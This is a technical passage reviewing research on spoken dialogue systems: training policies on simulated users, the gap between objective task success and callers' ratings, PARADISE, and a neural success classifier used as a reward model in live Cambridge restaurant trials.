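At that time, researchers usually tested a policy on the same simulated user they had trained it on. In 2005, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues had shown in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* that this could be misleading. They fitted the bigram model, its revised version from 2000 and Pietquin's model to the travel-booking corpus, trained a policy on each for 100,000 dialogues, and tested every policy on all three. In each dialogue, the system earned 25 points for each of four slots it filled and another 25 for each it confirmed, and lost one point per action.

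The bigram policy averaged 129.9 points on the simulator it was trained on, but only 62.9 on Pietquin's. The first score made it look clearly better than the best hand-written system in the corpus, which had averaged 108.2 with people. By contrast, the policies trained on the two better simulators also did well on the bigram simulator.

The bigram policy often repeated a value it had understood, as in "flying to London", without asking a question. It had learned to do this because the bigram user tended to reply anyway, since the corpus contained replies to such turns. The other simulated users usually did not respond to a correct value, so the system repeatedly lost turns waiting for a reply.

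Testing a policy on a different simulator reveals a flaw in the first simulator only if the second does not share it. All three policies opened by asking for all four slots at once, and on average they requested more than 90% of the slots that were still unknown, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-written systems. A long list of questions would probably confuse people and cause more recognition errors, but none of the simulated users responded badly to one, so every policy scored well with this approach on every simulator.

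For this reason Schatzmann and colleagues also tried a test that needed no simulator. They measured how closely the system's acts in each recorded dialogue resembled those a learned policy would have chosen, and whether the closer dialogues scored higher. The correlation between similarity and score was 0.28 for the policy from Pietquin's simulator, 0.21 for the one from the 2000 model and 0.16 for the bigram policy. This ranking is plausible, but the correlations don't show how many points any of the policies would earn with people.

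In 2009 the Cambridge group repeated the exercise with agenda-based simulators. They trained two policies on the hand-set simulator and two on the fitted one, in each case one with simulated recognition errors and one without. For comparison they added a handwritten policy tuned on the hand-set simulator. They ran 15,000 dialogues at each of several noise levels, up to a semantic error rate of about 30%. The best scores were around 95, on a larger scale than the 20-point return.

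On the hand-set simulator, all four learned policies matched the hand-written one when there were no errors. As errors increased, the policies trained without noise deteriorated quickly, and at high error rates those trained with noise scored more than ten points higher. The policy from the fitted simulator deteriorated more slowly than the one from the hand-set simulator. The researchers attributed this to the more varied behaviour in its training.

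The fitted simulator was much harder, and policies scored about 40 points lower on it. Both policies trained on the hand-set simulator did worse on the fitted one than the hand-written policy. The policy trained with noise on the fitted simulator did better than the hand-written policy, though it had the advantage of being tested on the simulator it had trained on. It also roughly matched the best policies on the hand-set simulator, so what it had learned carried over, unlike what the other two had learned.

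If the results of these tests hold for people, the policy from the fitted simulator should do better than the one from the hand-set simulator, and training with noise should help whenever the recogniser makes many mistakes.

### The study with 36 people

To test the predictions, the researchers recruited 36 native speakers of British English who had never taken part in a trial of a spoken dialogue system. They compared three of the four learned policies: those trained with the hand-set simulator, the fitted simulator, and the fitted simulator with a 25% semantic error rate. The rest of the system was identical. Each person carried out two randomly chosen tasks with each policy, which made 216 dialogues, 72 per policy. Although the rooms were quiet, the system misunderstood something in 28.3% of the user turns.

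The first prediction was correct. The policy from the fitted simulator scored 83.15 on average, compared with 72.21 for the policy from the hand-set simulator. Asked after each dialogue, participants said they had completed the task in 70 of 72 dialogues (97.2%) with the fitted simulator's policy and 60 of 72 (83.3%) with the other. They also rated the fitted simulator's policy as easier to use. The difference in perceived completion has a p-value of 0.009, but the test treats the 72 dialogues as independent although each person contributed two of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this p-value implies.

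This was better evidence for simulated training than the 2007 trial, which had tested only one policy. With the same dialogue manager and recogniser, the choice of simulated user made a difference that people noticed.

Perceived completion was higher than objective completion. By the objective measure, the policy from the fitted simulator fully completed 63 of its 72 tasks (87.5%), but the participants counted at least seven of the failed dialogues as successes. Some had not asked for everything in the task description, and some had not noticed that the venue the system recommended did not match it.

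The second prediction was mostly wrong. The policy trained with noise did better than the one trained without it on objective partial completion, but it generally did worse on the other completion measures and on user satisfaction. The simulated error rate of 25% was close to the 28.3% that occurred in the trial, but the researchers had overestimated how much damage errors do. When they grouped the dialogues by how accurately the system had understood the user, the average score was only slightly lower at 50% accuracy than at 100%, although scores varied more at low accuracy.

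People may cope better because they can rephrase a request or speak more clearly after a misunderstanding. A simulated user cannot reduce errors this way if the error model corrupts its acts at a fixed rate, so a policy trained with it may spend turns on precautions that people do not need. The study did not test either explanation.

### Predicting well and training well

The simulators were also poor at predicting the scores themselves. When the system made very few recognition errors, people's dialogues averaged about 80 points across the three policies, while the hand-set simulator had predicted about 95 and the fitted one less than 60. The fitted simulator had trained the better policy even though its prediction was less accurate.

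The fitted simulator may have been so far off in 2009 because it had to react to situations that were rare or absent in the recordings. In the 2007 comparison, where its average return was within a point of people's, it was run with the same dialogue manager that had produced the recordings. The 2009 comparison instead used an MDP system, which acts on a single estimate of the dialogue's state rather than a probability distribution, and its policies were new.

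Simulators need different qualities for testing than for training. Williams had argued that a simulator for testing should above all rank policies correctly. Both Cambridge simulators ranked the fitted policy above the hand-set one, at least when there were errors, so they met this standard for those two policies but not for the one trained with noise. Rieser and Lemon had argued that a simulator for training should also be judged by whether it deviates enough from the behaviour in the data. Otherwise the policy may learn nothing about situations missing from a small corpus.

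An earlier experiment at the University of Pittsburgh supports this second argument. Ai, Tetreault and Litman, in *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, worked in 2007 with a spoken tutoring system for physics. The policy had to choose between strong feedback, such as "This is great!", and weak feedback, such as "Well...", so as to make students sound more certain of their answers. The researchers had 130 dialogues with 26 students and built three simulated students from them:

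- The probabilistic student gave correct or incorrect, certain or uncertain answers as often as real students had in the same situation.
- The restricted random student chose among these four kinds of answer with equal probability.
- The totally random student picked any recorded answer, whatever the question.

Each simulated student produced 40,000 dialogues for training a policy. The researchers then ran every policy in 500 dialogues with the probabilistic student and counted those in which certainty was above the old system's median. The old system would have scored about 250 on this measure. In the simplest set-up, the policy trained with the restricted random student exceeded the median in 390 dialogues, and the policy trained with the totally random student did so in 192. The policy trained with the probabilistic student did so in only 222, even though it was trained and tested on the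 same simulator.

Ai and colleagues suspected the corpus was too small. About a quarter of the possible dialogue states never occurred in it, so the probabilistic student seldom led the policy into them. The restricted random student visited more of the states that mattered in the test. The totally random student answered 90% of the questions wrongly and kept leading the policy into long sequences of corrections that rarely arose in the test. The restricted random student's advantage also depended on the measure. When the researchers compared average certainty instead, the three policies performed about the same in three of the four set-ups.

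No students took part in the test, so the result supports the value of variety but doesn't show that human students would have benefited. In her later thesis, *User Simulation for Spoken Dialog System Development* (2009), Ai similarly concluded that training does not always require a realistic simulated user. For testing, she found that a simulator based on the statistics of user behaviour could yield measures of system performance similar to those from people. The Cambridge study is a reason for caution about this second finding, because its fitted simulator was also statistical and underestimated people's scores by at least 20 points.

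In both experiments, the simulator with more varied behaviour was better for training. At Pittsburgh this was the less realistic simulator, and in Cambridge it was the one fitted to data, so realism itself does not explain the results. But the evidence was thin, because only the Cambridge study involved people, and it compared just two simulators.

### A simulator with 27 trainable parameters

The hidden-agenda method did not extend easily to users who change their minds. For their more elaborate simulator, Keizer and colleagues therefore used a simpler method of estimation in 2010. They inferred the user's goal from the complete recording before training began. If a person asks for something central, for example, the program adds area=central to the goal. It then gives the simulated user the recorded system act and lets it respond many times, each time with different random decisions. When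 a response matches what the person said, the program records the decisions that led to it. The estimate for each option is its share of the successful decisions:

θᵢⱼ = c(DPᵢ = dᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ c(DPᵢ = dᵢⱼ)

Here c is the number of times option j was chosen at decision point i in a matching response. Some decisions repeat, such as whether to add another constraint to the same utterance. For these, the parameter is one divided by the average number of decisions, so if people needed two decisions on average, the simulated user stops with probability 0.5 each time.

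The researchers fitted the simulator to 541 dialogues and tested it on 175. They tried two methods of handling turns that the simulator could not reproduce. The first corrected the simulator's state and continued with the next turn, and the second abandoned the rest of the dialogue. With the first method, the simulator reproduced only 59% of the turns in either set. The second method could use just 33% of the turns in the training set but gave better estimates on nearly every measure. The table shows its results on the test dialogues.

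| Parameters | F-score | Distance, types of act | Distance, full acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All options equally likely | 11.9 | 2.18 | 2.95 |
| Set by hand | 40.2 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Fitted to recordings | 39.9 | 0.15 | 1.42 |
| Always the likeliest option | 47.4 | 0.84 | 2.41 |

The F-score combines the share of simulated items that match the person's act with the share of the person's items that the simulator reproduces. The Kullback-Leibler distances measure how much the simulator's overall frequencies of acts differ from people's, with zero meaning no difference. Fitting did not improve the simulator's predictions of what a particular person would say next, but it brought the mix of acts much closer to the human one.

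The simulator that always chose the likeliest option had the best F-score, because the most common response is the best guess for any single turn. But its behaviour was far too uniform, and a policy trained on it did much worse with the other simulators. Keizer and colleagues tested their policies in 3,000 dialogues at each of 11 error rates. Policies trained on fitted simulators and those trained on hand-set ones each did best on the kind of simulator they were trained on, and the two groups were about equally robust when averaged over all the simulators. The researchers thought fitting would probably improve performance with people, but they did not test this.

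Gaps in a simulator's behaviour also matter for a reward model like the one Su and colleagues trained on agenda-based dialogues in 2015. If people behave in ways the simulator cannot reproduce, as they did in about 41% of turns in the 2010 test, the training data contain no examples of how such turns relate to success.

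## When objective success and the user's own rating disagree (2011–2013)

A policy that learns directly from people cannot pick up a simulator's flaws. For years such learning was impractical because a POMDP policy needed on the order of 100,000 training dialogues. By 2011 the Cambridge group had cut the number to a few hundred by estimating the Q-function with a Gaussian process. It could also recruit callers cheaply through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues paid $0.20 per call there, compared with $0.80 for people who came to their laboratory (*Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk*).

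The learner still needed a judgement at the end of each call. With paid subjects, this could be objective success (Obj) or the caller's own rating, subjective success (Subj), but the two often disagreed.

### The forgotten address

Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, give the example of a caller whose task is to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The caller asks for an expensive place that serves English food, and the system recommends Cote. The caller asks for the phone number, gets it and hangs up. The objective label is failure because the system never gave the address, but the caller got everything they asked for and rates the call a success.

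If we count this dialogue as three turns, the return is 0 − 3 = −3 by the objective label and 20 − 3 = 17 by the caller's rating. The system made no mistake, so training on the objective label would teach it to avoid correct acts. It might even learn to read out every fact about a restaurant in case the caller forgets to ask for one.

Such calls are common, because paid subjects have no real need for the information. In 2015 Su and colleagues estimated that at least 20% of calls fail the objective test because the caller strayed from the task, even though the system may have answered everything. The test is deliberately strict because it has to make sure that paid subjects try out the system properly, as Su and colleagues explained in 2018.

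### Learning from callers' ratings

In 2011, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues used callers' ratings as the reward in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*. Over 24 days, 252 people made 2,960 calls to a system with information on about 400 restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. A typical task was to find a pub that allowed children and had a television, and to get its address, phone number and postcode. After each call, the caller pressed 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the system updated its policy.

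The policy started from random behaviour, and one early caller who asked whether a pub allowed children was told its phone number. To limit such replies, the researchers had the system draw a possible value of Q for each act from the Gaussian process's estimate and perform the act with the highest draw, instead of sometimes picking any act at random. This method rarely chooses acts that have clearly done badly before, but it still sometimes tries acts whose value is uncertain.

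After 680 calls, callers rated the policy about as successful as one trained on simulated users. The researchers then continued the training, and the success rate drifted up and down instead of levelling off. They describe a cycle of about 1,500 calls, though 2,960 calls contain barely two such cycles, and simulated training runs fluctuated too. More seriously, the callers' ratings and objective success, which had moved together at first, diverged around call 1,500. Speech recognition was worse in the later calls, but this does not explain the divergence.

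The researchers therefore checked how often callers reported success when the system had completed the whole task and when it had not.

| | Random policy | Policy learning from callers | Policy trained on simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Caller reported success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Task fully completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Success reported if task complete | 80% | 94% | 94% |
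| Success reported if task incomplete | 26% | 57% | 68% |

Callers easily noticed failure when the system behaved absurdly, but when it behaved sensibly they tended to assume the call had gone well. For the policy learning from callers, a completed task earned an average of 20 × 0.94 = 18.8 points before the turn penalty, and an incomplete one earned 20 × 0.57 = 11.4. Completing the task therefore added only 7.4 points instead of 20. The difference was 10.8 points for the random policy and 5.2 for the one trained on simulated users, so the ratings were least informative for the best policy. However, some of the incomplete tasks must have resembled the Cote call, where the caller's rating was fair.

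In simulations by Gašić and colleagues, giving the learner an inaccurate reward in 30% of dialogues harmed learning far more than corrupting the user's input at random rates of up to 50%. The belief tracker can correct a misunderstanding later in the conversation, but each dialogue is judged only once, at the end.

The figures in the table imply that the two judgements also disagreed in about 30% of the live calls. In roughly nine out of ten of these, the caller reported success although the task was incomplete. Errors like these, which mostly go in one direction, do not average out over many dialogues the way random errors do.

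### Learning only from calls on which both judgements agree

To test whether the disagreements were the cause, Gašić and colleagues took 1,952 of the recorded calls and selected the 1,362 in which the caller's rating matched the objective label. They trained one policy on all 1,952 calls and another on the filtered set, then tested both on simulated users at semantic error rates from 0 to 50%. The policy trained on the filtered calls did better, despite having 30% less data. The test favoured it somewhat, because success with a simulated user is measured objectively and the filter removes every rating that contradicts the objective label.

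Two years later, *On-line policy optimisation of Bayesian spoken dialogue systems via human interaction* (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues) applied the filter during live training, so the system learned from a call only if Obj = Subj. The system had a different dialogue manager, whose policy used 129 features of the belief state instead of four. The domain covered about 150 Cambridge restaurants. Some tasks were harder than before because callers might have to find a second restaurant or accept an alternative when nothing matched.

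Of the first 1,274 calls, 1,081 passed the filter. The average return rose smoothly until it matched that of a policy trained on simulated users. The researchers then tested the policy learned from 1,000 live calls on new calls and compared it with two policies trained on an agenda-based simulator.

| Training dialogues | Test calls | Success | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with people | 410 | 96.8% | 13.4 |
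| 10,000 simulated | 400 | 93.5% | 12.5 |
| 100,000 simulated | 397 | 91.2% | 11.6 |

The policy trained with people was significantly better than the two trained with the simulator. The researchers suspected that longer training had overfitted one of them to the simulator, but the difference between their success rates is within the margin of error. The success rates appear to come from the callers' own ratings, so all three are probably too high.

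It is also unclear how much the filter contributed to the smooth learning, because the dialogue manager and the exploration method had changed since 2011. The published learning curve also ends at 1,274 calls, before the point where the two measures had diverged in 2011.

The filter discarded 30% of the calls researchers had paid for in the 2011 test and 15% in 2013. In a 2015 experiment, Su and colleagues needed about 850 calls to obtain 500 usable ones, a loss of about 41%.

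The filter also biases the sample. At the 2011 rates, it keeps 94% of the calls with a completed task but only 43% of the others. It rightly removes calls like the one about Cote. But it also removes calls in which the system recommends a restaurant in the wrong part of town and the caller doesn't notice, so the system never loses points for mistakes that callers miss.

The filter cannot be used with real users, because Obj requires a known goal. Paid subjects are also an imperfect substitute for real users. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) compared 102 calls by recruited subjects with 200 calls by the public to the same bus information line in Pittsburgh. The public interrupted the system and asked for help more often. The system found enough information to answer a query in 80.7% of the recruited subjects'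 calls and 67% of the public's.

### Asking users, predicting their satisfaction or hiring experts

Many real users don't respond when asked to rate their calls. As Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013) point out in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, most callers want a quick answer, and extra questions make the call longer and more expensive. According to Su and colleagues, those who do respond may be too polite to report a failure, while paid subjects may worry that a bad rating will affect their pay. Jurčíček and colleagues checked 30 rated calls and found that all the calls marked as failures had failed, but so had many of those marked as successful.

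Another approach is to predict satisfaction from measurements of the dialogue. The best-known method is PARADISE, which Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed in 1997:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σᵢ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success, and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number used to repair misunderstandings. The function N puts these measures on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. To find the weights α and wᵢ, researchers have people carry out set tasks and fill in a satisfaction survey, then fit the formula to their answers by linear regression. They can then predict satisfaction without further surveys.

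Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for 16 users of two train-timetable systems. The regression gives task success, measured by κ, a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. System A has an average κ of 0.83 but needs 27 repair utterances per dialogue, while system B has a κ of 0.66 and needs about 10. B gets the higher performance score, 0.44 against −0.44. A policy trained on such a score could therefore give up some task success to have fewer repairs.

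The obstacle for real users is κ. To calculate it, a program compares the information exchanged in the dialogue with an answer key for the task:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that match the key, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. Without a set task there is no key. *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems*, a companion paper by Walker, Litman and colleagues, acknowledges that in field studies someone has to judge whether users accomplished their tasks. PARADISE therefore needs the missing judgement of task success as an input.

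The weights may not carry over to another system either. In 2006, Hajdinjak and Mihelič's *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* applied the method to two experiments with a weather information service. A hidden person interpreted the users' speech in both experiments and also chose the responses in the first, but a program chose them in the second. The resulting formulas for user satisfaction had no predictor in common. They explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction in the first experiment and 26% in the second.

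Experts can also judge recorded calls. Ultes and colleagues studied 128 calls to the Pittsburgh bus system, in which both the callers and trained students had rated every exchange on a five-point scale. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66, and they recommended using experts instead of users because expert ratings are easier to collect. Su and colleagues objected that reliable expert ratings are hard to obtain. Earlier work with this scale used three raters for each exchange, so the 2,897 exchanges in these calls would require almost 8,700 judgements. Rating whole calls would be quicker, but a policy that learns after every call would still have to wait for each rating. The Cambridge group later tried to avoid these problems with a success classifier trained on simulated dialogues, and then with a reward model that allows for errors in users' ratings.

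### Three meanings of success

Even perfectly accurate judges could disagree about a call, because "success" can mean that the system met the assigned goal, that it supplied everything the user asked for, or that the user was content. In the Cote call, the system supplied everything the caller asked for and left the caller content, but did not meet the assigned goal. If the system instead gives the number of a restaurant in the wrong part of town and the caller doesn't notice, the call succeeds only in that the caller is content.

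Jurčíček and colleagues scored the same calls in all three ways. To check whether the system had supplied everything the caller asked for, they used a program that inferred the goal from the caller's words and treated a change of mind as a new goal. The speech recogniser had got more than half the words wrong, so they paid other Mechanical Turk workers to transcribe the recordings. To judge whether callers were content, they asked them whether they had found all the information they were looking for. The table gives results for two versions of the system, one that built its sentences from templates and one that had learned how to phrase them.

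| Callers and system | Calls | Assigned goal met | Everything asked for supplied | Caller content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, templates | 403 | 28.8% | 44.8% | 64.3% |
| Mechanical Turk, learned phrasing | 130 | 37.7% | 55.9% | 56.2% |
| Laboratory, templates | 199 | 46.7% | 42.0% | 65.3% |
| Laboratory, learned phrasing | 101 | 49.5% | 55.7% | 60.4% |

In the laboratory, a supervisor checked that callers followed their tasks. This is probably why the score based on the assigned goal was much closer to the score based on what callers asked for than it was outside the laboratory. The supervisor also advised callers on how to rate consistently, but with the template system their ratings were still more than 20 points above the score based on what they asked for.

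How success is measured can also change which system looks better. The version with learned phrasing supplied everything callers asked for significantly more often, on Mechanical Turk and in the laboratory. Callers in both groups gave it lower ratings, but these differences are within the margin of error.

An agenda-based simulated user asks for every item its goal requires, such as an address, so meeting the goal is nearly the same as supplying everything the user asked for. Objective labels from simulated dialogues can therefore train a reward model to predict whether a system has answered its user's questions, but they contain no information about whether a person would have been satisfied with the conversation.

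## Training a success classifier on simulated dialogues (2015)

In 2015, Su and colleagues used labelled dialogues from an agenda-based simulated user to train neural networks to classify dialogues as successful or unsuccessful. One of the networks then supplied the reward while a dialogue system learned from real users. The researchers no longer needed to collect ratings from callers or discard calls on which the rating and the objective measure disagreed. El Asri and colleagues had earlier learned a reward function from expert-labelled dialogues but had not used it to train a policy with real users.

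The method has four steps:

1. Train several policies from scratch against the simulated user and record the dialogues.
2. Label each dialogue as a success or failure by checking it against the simulated user's goal.
3. Convert each turn into a list of 617 numbers that does not include the goal.
4. Train a network to predict the success or return of the whole dialogue from these lists.

A policy that starts from random behaviour fails often at first and succeeds more often as it learns, so its training produces both successful and failed dialogues. A finished policy would produce few failures. The researchers used about equal numbers of successes and failures, since otherwise a network could score well by always predicting the more common outcome. The semantic error rate was 15%.

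### From turns to numbers

Suppose in the second turn the system asks for the area, and the recogniser cannot tell whether the user said "north" or "south". The table shows how the 617 numbers represent this turn.

| Part | Numbers | What it represents | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's act | 21 | The type of the most likely user act, such as inform, request or bye | 1 for inform, 0 for the other 20 types |
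| Belief state | 575 | Probabilities for what the user wants and for what has happened so far | 0.5 for north, 0.3 for south, and so on |
| System's act | 20 | The type of the system's act, such as request_area or confirm_food | 1 for request_area, 0 for the other 19 types |
| Turn number | 1 | The turn as a share of the maximum of 30 | 2/30, or about 0.07 |

The belief state takes up most of the list because it has a separate number for each area, price range and type of food. Su and colleagues chose these four parts because a person rating a transcript would need much the same information.

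The numbers describe the dialogue as the system received it, after the error generator had corrupted some of the user's acts. A system has only this information when it talks to a person. The labels come from the uncorrupted goal, so the network can learn to use this information to recognise failures caused by misunderstandings.

The network has no access to the goal or the restaurant database, and it receives only the general type of the system's act. For example, inform_byname means that the system gave information about a particular restaurant, but does not indicate whether that restaurant is cheap or in the north. If the system recommends an unsuitable place, the network has to infer this from other signs, such as a correction from the user in the next turn.

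### The recurrent and convolutional networks

Dialogues differ in length, but the output has to be a single judgement. The recurrent network deals with this by processing one turn at a time and updating a summary of the dialogue, known as the hidden layer, which here consists of 300 numbers:

hₜ = σ(W₁ fₜ + W₂ hₜ₋₁)

In this formula, fₜ is the list of 617 numbers for turn t, hₜ₋₁ is the summary after the previous turn, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights that stay the same from turn to turn. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. After the last turn, N, a final set of weights w₃ converts the summary into the probability that the dialogue was a success:

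p = σ(w₃ · h_N)

This network has 617 × 300 + 300 × 300 + 300 weights, or about 275,000, not counting a few hundred constants. After each dialogue, training calculates how much each weight contributed to the error at the end, working backwards from the last turn to the first, and adjusts the weights accordingly. With so many weights and one label per dialogue, a network can easily memorise its examples, so the researchers used another 1,000 dialogues to check for this.

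The summary can preserve the order of events. Su (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, later tested whether this matters by averaging the lists of numbers over all the turns of a dialogue and giving the result to an ordinary network with a hidden layer of the same size. This network did worse than the recurrent one. An average can show that the user asked for a phone number and that the system answered a question, but not which came first.

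The convolutional network processes the whole dialogue at once, as a table with 617 rows and one column per turn. A filter is a table of weights with 617 rows and 30 columns. The network slides it along the dialogue, multiplying the overlapping entries at each position and adding up the products. A high total means that the turns there resemble the pattern in the filter, which might be a request followed by an answer.

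Before sliding the filters along a dialogue, the program adds 29 columns of zeros to each end so that even a one-turn dialogue is wide enough. Each filter then has 35 possible positions on a six-turn dialogue, and the program keeps only its highest total (max-pooling). The 50 filters therefore produce 50 numbers for a dialogue of any length, and a small ordinary network turns these into a prediction.

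The 50 filters contain about 925,000 weights, more than three times as many as the whole recurrent network. This may be one reason the convolutional network performed less well with a small training set.

### Three things to predict

Su and colleagues trained both kinds of network on three different targets. The simplest is the label itself, with y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

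loss = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

If the network gives a dialogue a 0.9 probability of success, the loss is about 0.1 if the dialogue succeeded and 2.3 if it failed, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. When the network later serves as a reward model, the system receives 20 points if the predicted probability is above 0.5 and none otherwise, and it loses one point per turn either way.

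The second target is the return, with each possible value treated as a separate class. In a dialogue of at most 30 turns, the return can be any whole number from −30 (a failure after 30 turns) to 19 (a success after one turn), which makes 50 classes. If the correct return is 14, an ordinary classifier would be penalised as much for predicting 13 as for predicting −6. The researchers therefore spread each correct answer over the neighbouring values in a bell shape, so that near misses are penalised less.

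The third target is also the return, but the network outputs a single number, and training minimises the squared error. With both of these targets, the prediction already includes the penalty for length, so the system doesn't lose further points during the dialogue. Adding the number of turns to a predicted return gives about 20 for a success and about 0 for a failure, so the success label can be recovered.

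### Tests on simulated dialogues

The researchers trained every version on 18,000 dialogues and again on 1,000, then tested each on two further sets. The first had 1,000 dialogues with the same 15% error rate as the training data and equal numbers of successes and failures. The second, which was less like the training data, had 12,000 dialogues from three policies that had learned from scratch at error rates of 0, 15, 30 and 45%, with successes and failures in whatever proportion they occurred.

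With 18,000 training dialogues, all the networks classified success correctly more than 93% of the time on both test sets. The recurrent network was usually better than the convolutional one, and its estimates of the return had a root-mean-square error of about 3 points on the first set and 5 on the second.

For the version that predicts success or failure, we can convert these errors into an accuracy. The number of turns is known, so a correct judgement gives exactly the right return and a wrong one misses by 20 points:

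typical error = 20 × √(share of wrong judgements)

An error of 3 points therefore corresponds to about one wrong judgement in 44 dialogues, and an error of 5 points to one in 16. The network made more mistakes on dialogues with error rates that were not in its training data, but it was usually right.

The networks were less accurate when trained on 1,000 dialogues, though Su and colleagues considered them reasonably robust. The networks that predicted only success or failure did best in this test, and the researchers chose the recurrent one for the live trial.

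If the classifier is right about 93% of successes and 93% of failures, a learning system receives on average 18.6 points for a successful dialogue and 1.4 for a failed one, before the turn penalty. The difference is 17.2 points, whereas the callers' ratings of 2011 gave a difference of only 7.4 points between complete and incomplete tasks. The classifier would therefore separate success from failure much more clearly than those ratings did, if it were as accurate with people as with the simulated user.

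However, the classifier's mistakes would matter more as the policy improved. Once 90 of every 100 dialogues succeed, a classifier with this accuracy labels about 16 as failures, including about six that succeeded. The system loses 20 points in each of these mislabelled successes, even though it behaved correctly.

A classifier can also score well on simulated dialogues by relying on their length. Su tested a method that used only the number of turns, predicting the share of training dialogues of the same length that had succeeded. The recurrent networks were more accurate, but the test showed that length and success were highly correlated. Part of the networks' accuracy may therefore depend on how long simulated users persist with a failing dialogue.

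### The live trial

For the trial, Su and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave them set tasks in the Cambridge restaurant domain. They compared two ways of rewarding the system. The baseline had access to the tasks and learned only from calls in which the objective measure agreed with the caller's rating. The other system relied entirely on the classifier for its reward. The researchers trained three policies with each method, starting each policy from random behaviour and training it on 500 dialogues.

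The classifier could judge every call, while the baseline needed about 850 calls to obtain 500 usable ones. The published comparison hides some of this advantage because it uses the same number of training dialogues for both methods. After 500 calls, the baseline would have had only about 300 dialogues to learn from.

The researchers then switched off learning and collected another 600 dialogues, about 100 for each policy. Callers said whether they had succeeded and rated the dialogue from 0 to 5. The table gives the results with one standard error and, in the last column, the 95% confidence interval for the difference.

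| Measure | Baseline | Classifier | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective success | 84.9 ± 2.2% | 89.5 ± 1.7% | 4.6 points | −0.8 to 10.0 |
| Quality, 0 to 5 | 3.77 ± 0.087 | 3.94 ± 0.068 | 0.17 | −0.05 to 0.39 |

The intervals follow from a standard formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends when two systems report only their averages and standard errors. For subjective success, the standard error of the difference is

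√(2.2² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.78

and the interval extends 1.96 × 2.78, or about 5.4 points, on either side of 4.6. Both intervals include zero, so the trial does not establish that the classifier trained better policies. The second measure adds little independent support, because the question behind the quality rating was "Do you think this dialogue was successful?"

Finding no difference between two methods does not show that they are equally good. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* explains that medical researchers handle this problem by deciding in advance how much worse a new treatment may be. They call the treatment "not substantially worse" if the confidence interval excludes a loss of that size. This approach is useful when the new treatment is cheaper or safer than the standard one, as the classifier was cheaper than the filter. Su and colleagues set no such margin, but the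 confidence interval for subjective success excludes a loss of more than about one percentage point.

This interval is probably too narrow. The standard errors are about the size expected from 300 independent dialogues per method, but the dialogues came from only three policies, and some policies may have turned out better than others by chance. Under Miller's formula for grouped data, if differences between policies accounted for only 1% of the variation in the ratings, the standard error would be about 1.4 times as large, and the interval would run from roughly −3 to 12 points. The trial therefore supports the claim that the classifier was at most a few points worse than the baseline.

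In 2015 the researchers wrote of "slightly improved performance", but in 2018 Su and colleagues more modestly called the two methods comparable. The 2018 account reports the same numbers of training dialogues but describes the classifier as using 74 domain-independent features, whereas the 2015 one mentions only the 617-number version.

All these results depend on callers' opinions. The researchers reasonably left out objective success because callers often strayed from their tasks. But callers tend to overlook mistakes, as the 2011 trial had shown, so a policy that had learned to make plausible mistakes could still have received good ratings.

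The simulated user needed to build this classifier could also train the policy directly. The argument for training with people instead is that it relies less on the simulator, because the policy learns from how people actually respond and the simulator influences only the final judgement of success. In 2013, a policy trained with people did better than two trained in simulation. The 2015 trial did not include a policy trained only on the simulated user, so it doesn't show whether this advantage remains when the reward comes from a classifier trained on simulated dialogues.

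### Why simulated labels might apply to people

Su and colleagues expected the classifier to work for people because the simulated user normally tells the system about its whole goal.

The argument becomes clearer if we write the label Y as a function of the goal G and the dialogue D:

Y = s(G, D)

The classifier receives only D. But if the user always states the whole goal, one can work out G from the dialogue, so that G = g(D) and

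Y = s(g(D), D)

The label now depends almost entirely on the dialogue, so a network can learn to predict it without receiving the goal. Even in simulation, the network can't always infer the label from the dialogue, because recognition errors hide some of what the user said and the network can't look up the restaurant in the database.

In the call about Cote, the caller forgot to ask for the address. A simulated user with the same task would normally have asked. In the training data, a user who gets a phone number and says goodbye therefore almost always wanted only the phone number, so the dialogue is labelled a success. The classifier should label the caller's dialogue a success too, and not penalize the system for what the caller forgot.

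The argument is weaker when the user has a preference that the system should have discovered. Suppose two callers ask for a Chinese restaurant in the north, and the system recommends an expensive one without asking about price. Both get the phone number and hang up after three turns. One is happy to pay, but the other wanted somewhere cheap and finds out about the prices later. Any classifier must give these identical dialogues the same score, although only one caller got what they wanted.

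A classifier trained on fully disclosed goals would probably count both dialogues as successes, because a simulated user who wanted somewhere cheap would have said so. Each dialogue would then have a return of 20 − 3 = 17. Asking about price would have added a turn and reduced the return to 16, so the policy would learn not to ask, even though the question would have helped the second caller.

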